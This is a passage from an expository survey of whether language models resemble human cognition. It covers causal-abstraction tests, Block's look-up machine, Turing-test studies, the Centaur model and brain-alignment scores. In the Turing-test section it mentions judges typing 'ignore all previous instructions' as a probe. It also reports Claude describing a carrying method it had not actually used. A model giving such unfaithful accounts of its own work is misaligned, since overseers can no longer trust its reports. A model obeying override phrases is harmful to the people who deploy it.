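Agreement of this kind doesn't show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A constructive abstraction, as defined in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), does specify this. Each variable of the algorithm must have its own set of units, the sets must not overlap, and a function must convert the units' values into the variable's value. Any units left over correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The separate sets play a similar role to the separate regions in Chalmers's account.

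The usual way to test for causal abstraction is an interchange intervention, which runs a system on one input, the base, but gives one of its variables the value it would have on another input, the source. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first storing $S$, the sum of the first two, in a set of units $U$. Write $N(b)$ for the network's answer to the base $b$, $A(b)$ for the algorithm's answer, and $U(s)$ and $S(s)$ for the values that $U$ and $S$ take on the source $s$. The hypothesis requires that

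$$N_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)$$

for every base and every source.

Suppose we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and record the activations of $U$, which should stand for $1 + 2 = 3$. We then run it on 4, 5, 6, overwrite $U$ with the recorded activations, and let the later layers finish. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 3 and 6 and answers 9 instead of 15. Only a network with something in the role of $S$ should give this wrong answer. A machine that looks up all three numbers at once in a stored list has nothing in that role, so it fails the test. If we replace the list entry it found with the entry for 1, 2, 3, it answers 6.

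However, a single swap can mislead. With these numbers, every hypothesis in which a sum of two numbers is stored predicts 9. Using 2, 1, 9 as a second source distinguishes these hypotheses.

| What $U$ holds | Answer to 4, 5, 6 with $U$ taken from 1, 2, 3 | Answer to 4, 5, 6 with $U$ taken from 2, 1, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first and second numbers | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the second and third | 9 | 14 |
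| Sum of the first and third | 9 | 16 |
| The first number alone | 12 | 13 |
| The complete sum | 6 | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 15 | 15 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For a set $D$ of pairs of base and source, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[ N_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) \right],$$

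where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. At 100%, the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and below that only approximately, in the terms of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

Even a result of 100% doesn't show that the network has added the first two numbers, because if $U$ held them separately, swapping both would also give 9 every time. To rule this out, researchers must also find that they can no longer swap one number without the other.

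Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested all these hypotheses on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, so the model hadn't added anything yet. At layer 11, only the complete sum was left. Between those layers, the hypothesis about the first two numbers fitted better than those about the other pairs, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to the third while processing the second. But no partial sum fitted perfectly at any layer. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs, and they propose describing the model by a combination of algorithms. Even for three small numbers,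 then, there may be no simple yes or no answer to whether the model stores $S$.

The test can still distinguish between networks. In a 2021 study, Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, a transformer from Google, got 88% right on new examples and partly shared the causal structure of a logical algorithm for the task. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

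### When any network matches any algorithm

Networks usually spread a quantity over many units that also carry other information, so researchers can't just pick out the units that hold $S$. Instead they use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. Pîslar and colleagues used it with rotations, which only turn the coordinate axes.

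If the map can be more complicated than that, the test may lose its meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task, under a few further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations at every layer.
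- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Because every layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the numbers and compute $S$ itself. After a swap, it can set the activations to whatever values make the network output the predicted answer. The map, rather than the network, then does the addition. This resembles Chalmers's machine with a record of its inputs, which could also be matched to a calculation it never performed.

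The problem also appears in experiments, not just in the proof. Sutter and colleagues gave a family of language models called Pythia sentences to complete, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated map, it matched untrained models with random weights in 100% of swaps. It also matched, though less closely, two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

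The dilemma is that simple maps may miss what a network really does, since there is evidence that networks encode some concepts in non-linear ways, while complicated maps can find almost anything. Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution, but their experiments point to three restrictions that put content back into the test:

- **Linear maps.** These came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained, and roughly followed its ability to do the task.
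- **A limit on complexity.** A map with eight layers worked throughout training, even on random weights, while maps with one or two layers worked only later. A match that needs a simple map in a trained network and a complicated one in an untrained network probably reflects something the network learned.
- **New inputs.** When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data, the match broke down. A map that had found the network's own variable should have carried over.

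*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter version of the first restriction, with linear maps that can't amplify the activations they act on.

Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no effect on later computation. The model already has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Swapping this coordinate's value from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can then change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender. They also find such false features in trained models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They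 conclude that passing the interchange test is necessary but not sufficient for a network to count as implementing an algorithm.

### How fine must the match be?

A causal match also depends on which algorithm is compared and how detailed it is. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of brain emulation, from large functional modules, through networks of spiking neurons, down to molecules and quantum effects. In an informal poll at the workshop behind their roadmap, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail between a spiking network and a model that includes the chemistry inside neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reassesses the field, is organised around recording neural activity, mapping the brain's wiring and building computational models from both.

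People who want to emulate brains have good reason to ask for this much detail, because they want to reproduce everything a particular brain does, including functions nobody has described yet. If they copy the brain at a level below which the details average out, they don't need to know what each part is for. A coarser model would include only the functions its designers had thought of and might leave out something important.

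Functionalists hold that something is a memory or an emotion because of its causal role, so a match coarser than neuron for neuron can be enough. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many automata at once, depending on which part one examines and in how much detail, and any of them could be the relevant one. No two people's brains match neuron for neuron, so requiring that level of detail would imply that no two people have the same memory system.

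An explanation with too much detail can also misidentify the cause. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if many slightly different firing patterns all lead a person to recall the same name, what the patterns have in common explains the recall better than any one of them does.

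But a coarse match can be nearly worthless. Pîslar and colleagues note that an algorithm with no internal variables is trivially faithful to any network with the right outputs, and that each added variable is another way the algorithm could fail to match the network. Chalmers notes that any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour also implement a shared, simpler automaton. A functionalist who always chose the simplest automaton that produces the behaviour would therefore have to treat every system with that behaviour as the same, which is the view functionalism was meant to replace.

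A useful standard for comparing a language model with a brain system is the level at which neuroscientists describe the system's variables and how they affect one another. The emulation standard is too strict, since a transformer has no spikes or ion channels and would fail without an experiment. Defining the hippocampus as anything that stores information and returns it later is too loose, because a notebook would qualify. Neuroscientists might instead propose, for instance, that the hippocampus gives similar events distinct codes and restores a whole event from a fragment, and a model could fail on either point. Researchers need to choose that description before they look for a mapping, or they could keep simplifying it until the model passes.

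## Why can behaviour alone not settle the question?

Comparing outputs is the easiest way to compare a model with a person, because it needs neither a brain scanner nor access to the model's weights. But at least in principle, two systems can produce closely matching outputs over a wide range of situations through different mechanisms. Ned Block's hypothetical machine, for example, holds a conversation by looking up replies in a stored list of conversations.

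### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a test in which a judge and a machine converse by typing for an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers write out and store every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

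The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block estimates that there are about $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is directed at a definition. If being intelligent simply meant being able to reply sensibly, then even an imaginary machine that replied sensibly would have to be intelligent. Someone could amend the definition to exclude machines that need such an enormous search. But that would add a condition on what happens inside the machine, which is what Block wanted to establish.

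The reply is a good objection to a definition, but inferring a mechanism from a real model's behaviour is an empirical question, so the size of the table matters. A model with a trillion weights could store only a vanishingly small part of it. When such a model replies sensibly to a conversation that nobody has had before, it must be computing something. Behaviour and physics together therefore rule out a pure look-up table, but not any of the mechanisms that would fit in the available memory, including mixtures of stored answers and rules of thumb. Block describes one such mixture, which combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out key words and turns them into questions.

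Another of Block's examples is a bigger problem for anyone looking for brain-like parts. Suppose we meet Martians who behave just as people do, but psychologists find that their minds work by very different mechanisms. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Such Martians are physically possible, so a system could have all of our abilities without working the way we do.

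### Where conversation tests stand

Language models now pass the kind of test Block had in mind. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used the design Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 online workers, took turns as judge and human witness. They had five minutes per game, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

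Some of the models received a short prompt to convince the judge they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the person. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | 5 minutes, no persona | 5 minutes, persona | 15 minutes, persona |
|---|---|---|---|
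| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | Not applicable | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human more often than the real people it competed against. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit that idea better than a particular person does. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate without changing its weights. Any brain-like parts that training had produced were present with or without the persona, so the pass rate can't directly measure them. Most judges weren't looking for such parts either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

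In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report 36 games in Finnish in which judges tried to tell a human from ChatGPT 5.2. Judges identified the human correctly in 17 games, incorrectly in 16, and were undecided in three. Segersven and Henttonen had expected Finnish to be harder for a model than English, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language, but the results did not support this. With so few games, the study could have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart. Judges commonly made the mistake of treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

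When people can't tell a model's text from a person's, the texts may be alike, or the judges may be missing differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They asked people and GPT-5 to explain short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, then showed judges one answer from each. People picked out the human answer only a little more often than expected by chance. But a simple statistical classifier, which used features such as typos, punctuation and redundancy, was right 92.5% of the time for GPT-5 and 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5 was also a better judge than people. The study used single answers rather than conversations, but it shows that a model can fool most people without matching the distribution of human text. Passing a Turing test therefore establishes a weaker match in outputs than the one Block imagined.

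### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Psychology experiments should be harder to pass on style alone, because they record what each person chose under controlled conditions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, converted 160 of them into text, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. In a typical transcript, a person repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and learns how many points it gave. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. They left its original weights unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total, and called the result Centaur.

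Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured its fit by the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n ,$$

where $p_n$ is the probability the model gave to the choice that the person actually made on occasion $n$. A lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

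Centaur also outperformed both Llama and a specialised model when a familiar task came with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a choice between two options became a choice between three. When Centaur played a slot-machine task itself, with its own earlier choices as input, it earned about as many points as people and explored the options in a similar way. Its uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it, with an $R^2$ of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for Llama. Binz and colleagues report that the training also brought Centaur's activations closer to fMRI recordings of people learning from rewards or reading sentences, although they hadn't trained it on any brain data.

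Critics responded by testing Centaur outside the range of human ability. In posts about the model, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) describes lengthening the lists in a task where people repeat digits from memory. Most people manage about seven digits. Centaur sometimes repeated 256 perfectly, and in another task it could respond accurately within one millisecond when asked to. It can repeat long lists because the digits stay in its input, where attention heads can copy them, much as a person could read them from a sheet of paper. If its accuracy matches people's on lists of ordinary length, it has presumably learned how often people fail rather than sharing their memory limit.

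In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. If Centaur had followed the order, its predictions would have been far from what people did. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, as it did with no instructions. With everything removed except the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice. However, it fitted best with the original instructions, so they had some effect on its predictions. The transcript in the false-order test also still showed a person pressing both keys, so a model that predicted the person's choices well would have to disregard the order. The experiment is strong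 evidence that a model can fit behaviour well without understanding the task, but weaker evidence that Centaur can't understand it.

A broader criticism is that Centaur doesn't propose any mechanism. One critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that serious theories of memory exclude some possible findings, for example that memories become easier to retrieve as time passes. A model trained on such data with Centaur's method would probably fit them just as well. Orr and colleagues also call the claim about brain activity "serious overreach", because nobody has mapped Centaur onto the brain's large-scale organisation.

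Binz and colleagues anticipated some of this in their Nature paper. They tested whether Centaur would also predict non-human behaviour, using economic games played by people and by an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the people's responses but only 35% of the agent's. So the finished model is specific to people, though this doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' point that the same method could have produced a model of something else. Binz and colleagues also present Centaur as a first step towards a unified theory, and argue that a good predictor can guide researchers to better theories, but Centaur could do that without having any brain-like parts.

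*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring a human-like mind from matching outputs, because a system that thinks and one that doesn't would be rated as equal if their outputs matched. The paper calls this kind of inference functionalism, but it is closer to behaviourism, the view Block was criticising, since functionalists also care about what happens inside a system.

### Text that describes the test

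In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones therefore plays brilliantly without knowing much about chess. Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the extent that it echoes someone else's intelligence. Language models don't copy as directly as Jones does, but their training text is full of human performances and descriptions of them.

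Some questions that seem probing are easy for a language model to answer. In Jones and Bergen's study, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. They suggest this is because models have plenty of text to draw on about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A judge who asks about such things is therefore testing knowledge of what people write.

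Ratings of emotional words and pictures have the same weakness. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, asked GPT-4o to rate words for qualities such as happiness and fear. Its average ratings correlated with people's at about 0.9. But people often write about which things are happy or frightening, so a model can learn the answers from text. The human ratings also came from public datasets, and some may have been in the training text. However, GPT-4o's ratings varied less between runs than human ratings vary between people.

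Psychologists have published their classic experiments, usually with the results and an explanation, so a model may have been trained on the test it is taking, as Tosato and colleagues warn. Removing an experiment from Centaur's fine-tuning doesn't remove it from the pretraining of Llama, its base model, so a new test needs material that was unpublished when Llama was pretrained. Even new material may not be enough if the model recognises the type of experiment and predicts what people usually do in it.

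### False accounts and hidden differences

Asking the model how it reached an answer doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation can differ from what it computed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

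Claude's account explains addition well but misdescribes what the model had just done. The training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, so a model can learn to produce them without using the method. The parallel routes could still be humanlike, since people can estimate sums too. But no one could have discovered them from Claude's answer or explanation. Zhao and colleagues found a milder mismatch when GPT-5 explained how it distinguished human answers from machine ones. Its stated reasons only partly matched the features that predicted its choices, and people's explanations matched better.

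Networks can differ internally even when researchers have checked every output that matters and found almost no difference. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does over that area. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks by the standard method to draw the same pictures, and the copies were almost perfect.

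The differences appeared when Kumar and colleagues changed individual weights. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. They call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network splits what should be one thing into disconnected pieces and mixes up things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same problem, but results from networks this small can't show that. The results do show that two systems can produce exactly the same image and still respond quite differently to damage, and how a system responds to damage is one of the stronger criteria for whether it simulates a brain.

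### What behaviour can rule out

Behaviour is more useful for rejecting a hypothesis than for confirming one, provided the hypothesis makes a prediction that could fail. In the philosophy of severe testing, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on the Error Statistics blog (2026), describes how Bowers and colleagues applied this idea to networks that recognise images. The same idea applies to short-term memory. Repeating a list of five digits is a poor test of whether a model's memory is human-like, because almost any system could do it. A list of 256 digits is a severe test, which Centaur failed because it recalled far more digits than a person could.

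Errors are often more informative than correct answers. *CogBattery* (2026) gave dozens of language models the kinds of memory task that psychologists give people. Models and people both found it harder to repeat digits backwards than forwards, so comparing only the direction of the effect would have counted this as a match. But the size of the effect was very different. On forward lists of nine digits, models got 75% right and people 33%. On backward lists of only three, models got 61% right and people 96%. The digits remained visible to the models, so these scores don't measure their memory capacity, but they are evidence against the idea that models find the task hard for the same reasons as people. On the N-back task, models made some human-like errors, but also many that people rarely make.

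Unusual conditions can reveal differences between systems that behave alike in ordinary ones. The judges who did best in Jones and Bergen's study typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They may have done well because such messages are unlike most conversations in the training text, or better judges may have happened to use them.

Failures also need careful interpretation. GPT-4.5 failed the Turing test with students when it had no persona but passed when it had one, so the failure didn't show that it couldn't imitate a person. Reading times are a more instructive example, because researchers drew a conclusion from them that they later had to revise.

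People spend longer on words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word $w$ is by its surprisal,

$$s(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{the words before it}) .$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) reports that, within several families of models, the larger models predicted the next word better but their surprisals fitted human reading times worse. This is the opposite of what should happen if readers form expectations the way language models do.

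Names are part of the reason large models underestimate reading times. Suppose a large model has been trained on so much text that it gives the surname of a minor politician a probability of one half after the first name, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. A reader who has never heard of the politician may find the surname as surprising as a 10-bit word, and slow down. Oh and Schuler concluded that large models memorise too much for their predictions to resemble a person's.

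Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) replied in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that earlier studies had looked only at the last layer. They converted the activations at inner layers into next-word probabilities and calculated surprisal from those. At their best layers, large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did. Earlier layers tended to fit fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word. Later layers fitted slower ones, including an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

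So the poor fit ruled out the hypothesis that a large model's final predictions are like a reader's expectations, but there could still be a resemblance earlier in the computation that the outputs don't show. A large model has dozens of inner layers, though, which gives it more chances to fit the data by luck. The fairest comparison therefore chooses a layer using one set of readers and tests it on another.

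## How closely does activity inside language models match brain recordings?

Unlike reading times and test answers, which are outputs, a brain recording also captures some of what happens before the output. Researchers can compare the recording with a model's activations for the same text. They call this similarity brain alignment, a term unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Brain alignment bears mainly on representation, one of the five levels at which a model and a brain could match, although some researchers have also looked for a shared order of processing or used a model to control brain activity.

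### From recordings to a brain score

Most researchers in this field use an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain recordings from a language model's activations. Suppose a few people read 400 sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers divide each brain image into voxels, small cubes of tissue, and estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each sentence. They then run a language model on the same sentences and save its activations at one layer. Often they save only the activations at the last token, which is the only position with access to the whole sentence.

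They set aside 80 sentences for testing. With the other 320 they fit a ridge regression, which predicts the response of a voxel $v$ as a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_{w} \left( \lVert y_v - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 \right) .$$

Here $y_v$ lists the voxel's responses to the 320 sentences, and $X$ is a table of the model's activations with one row per sentence. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. A layer may have thousands of activations per sentence. With more weights than sentences, a regression without the penalty could reproduce every response exactly, including the noise. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by trying several values on parts of the training data.

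The fitted weights then predict the responses to the 80 test sentences. The raw score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses:

$$r_v = \mathrm{corr}\left( y_v^{\text{test}},\; X^{\text{test}} \hat{w}_v \right) .$$

The researchers repeat this with other sentences held out, then average the results across voxels and people. Many do this for every layer of the model and report the result from the best one.

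A flexible enough mapping can match almost any two systems, so it matters that this one is linear and is tested on new text. How much that text differs from the training text also matters. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found that raw scores on one dataset halved when they held out whole topics instead of randomly chosen sentences. With random sentences, the regression had already been fitted to other sentences from the same passages.

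Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the scanner picks up a slightly different signal each time the same person reads the same sentence. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach with those recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, measure how well other people's recordings predict those of a person they left out, and extrapolate to an unlimited number of other people. Dividing the raw score by the ceiling gives a normalised brain score. If the raw correlation is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.32, the brain score is

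$$\frac{0.20}{0.32} \approx 0.63 .$$

The 39% score in this example is a share of the variance that a perfect model would explain, not of all the variance in the recordings. The share of variance that a prediction explains is the square of the correlation, so this model explains 4% of the variance, while a perfect model would explain about 10%. The score also depends on the estimate of this ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes every model look better than it is.

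### Comparing similarities instead

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, normally fits no weights. For every pair of sentences $i$ and $j$, researchers measure how different the model's activations are, $d^{\text{model}}_{ij}$, and how different the patterns of brain activity are, $d^{\text{brain}}_{ij}$. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}_{\text{rank}}\left( d^{\text{model}}_{ij},\; d^{\text{brain}}_{ij} \right) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j .$$

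The score in representational similarity analysis (RSA) is high if the pairs of stimuli that are most alike in the model also produce the most similar brain activity. A regression that predicts a voxel's activity from the model's activations can give almost no weight to irrelevant activations, whereas RSA usually counts all of them. A model can therefore contain the relevant information and still get a low RSA score.

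AlKhamissi and colleagues prefer regression for language data because it distinguishes real text from random strings of tokens more clearly than RSA does. But regression needs many stimuli per person. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 170 people, who each thought of original uses for only about 23 objects, such as a kite. That was too few objects to fit a regression, but it provided 253 pairs per person for RSA.

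Ismayilzada and colleagues studied two sets of brain regions outside the language network that are involved in creative thinking. Larger models matched one of them, the default mode network, more closely than smaller models did. Models that produced more original ideas matched both more closely. These relationships were clearest before the models began writing an answer. But the researchers scored each model by its best layer, so a larger model with more layers had more chances to score well.

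### The founding studies

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large comparison of this kind, between 43 models and three sets of brain recordings. In the first set, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, and in the second they listened to five-minute stories. In the third, people read sentences one word at a time while electrodes placed directly on the brain recorded its activity, a method called electrocorticography.

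GPT2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, did best overall. It came close to the noise ceiling for the passages and the electrode recordings but reached only 32% of it for the stories. Earlier models typically accounted for at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. The ceilings were low: 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the electrodes and 0.20 for the stories. Even a model that reached the highest ceiling would explain only about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who used more datasets and stricter tests, conclude that current models still fall short of the ceiling.

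Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, whereas performance on other language tasks didn't predict the scores. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) likewise connected the match between models and brain recordings to next-word prediction.

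In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) recorded a much larger group, 102 people, for two hours each as they responded to 400 separate sentences. They found that the middle layers of a transformer predict brain activity best. Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, which makes sense if the first layers still mostly represent individual words and the last ones are specialised for choosing the next token.

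### The match levels off early in training

If prediction drives the match, a model should become more brain-like as long as its predictions keep improving. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this on eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They took 34 snapshots of each model, from before training until it had seen about 300 billion tokens, and scored how well each snapshot matched five sets of recordings from the brain's language network.

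An untrained model's brain alignment was already about half that of a trained one. Alignment stayed near that level for the first 128 million tokens of training, then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the remaining 97% of training. It correlated with next-word prediction only up to about 2 billion tokens. Schrimpf and colleagues' correlation therefore describes differences between models of very unequal ability, and doesn't imply that better prediction always brings a model closer to the brain.

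Alignment rose in a similar way to formal competence, which AlKhamissi and colleagues measured with tests of grammar. Functional competence, which they measured with tests of world knowledge, common sense and social reasoning, developed later and kept improving after alignment had levelled off. One would expect this if the language network handles language and other parts of the brain handle reasoning. The timing also roughly matches that in the study of left-right asymmetry, which followed a different model.

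The evidence for a causal link between grammatical ability and brain alignment is weaker. Any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will be correlated over training, whether or not one causes the other. Alignment also began to rise before the grammar scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the grammar tests miss early, gradual improvement because they mark each answer only as right or wrong.

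Researchers disagree about whether larger models match the brain better. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size didn't reliably predict alignment once they used the same number of units from each model. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, also tested Pythia models, reduced each layer's activations to 50 dimensions, and found that alignment increased with size before levelling off in the largest models. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* also supports a benefit from size. The studies differ in their recordings and in how they select or compress the activations, so equalising the number of dimensions hasn't resolved the disagreement.

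### Layer order and the order of brain responses

Raugel and colleagues mainly studied timing. fMRI is too slow to show the order in which the brain processes a word, so they used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. Their recordings came from three people as each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They compared the recordings with activity in 22 models, up from 17 in the conference version.

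They used ridge regression to predict each model's activations from the MEG sensors, the reverse of the usual direction. They fitted a separate regression for each moment from 2.5 seconds before a word began to 3 seconds after, and for each of nine layers spread through the model. They then noted when the match was strongest for each layer. If the brain and the model go through similar stages in the same order, the strongest match should come later for deeper layers.

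Deeper layers best matched the brain recordings at later times. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its peak match was 0.99. This figure measures how regularly the peaks are ordered, not how well the recordings and activations predict each other, so it isn't a brain score. Averaging over models also smooths out irregularities, and GPT2-XL alone had a correlation of 0.85. Untrained models showed no such order.

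The order depended on how much the model had learned and how much text it could use:

| Condition | Correlation between layer depth and peak time |
|---|---|
| Smallest Pythia model, 14 million weights | 0.44, not statistically significant |
| Largest Pythia model, 12 billion weights | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, given each word without context | 0.19, not statistically significant |
| Llama-3.2 3B, given 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |

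The order was present for both the most expected quarter of words, with a correlation of 0.92, and the most surprising quarter, with 0.83, and the peak times didn't differ significantly between the two. The order therefore probably doesn't just reflect prediction, though the brain may anticipate words as language models do. Models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, had similar alignment scores but a much weaker order. The order did appear in two models that aren't standard transformers, so it doesn't require that design.

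*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports a similar order for GPT2-XL and Llama 2 in electrical recordings from within Broca's area, a frontal language region. Because the order appears within one region, it can't be due only to signals moving from hearing areas to language areas.

Raugel and colleagues found the same result in each of their three listeners, but couldn't estimate from so few how much it varies across the population. The finding addresses only part of the strictest of the five criteria for simulating a brain, the same organisation in time. Even if the brain and a model follow the same order, the brain could repeat steps that the model performs once, and the two could use different calculations to go from words to meaning.

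### Conversation and other languages

Most recordings come from people who listen or read in silence. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) used fMRI recordings of seven Japanese speakers who talked with someone outside the scanner about subjects such as family and happy moments. The researchers gave the transcripts to three language models adapted to Japanese, and fitted separate encoding models for speaking and listening. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the encoding models allowed for delays of 2 to 9 seconds.

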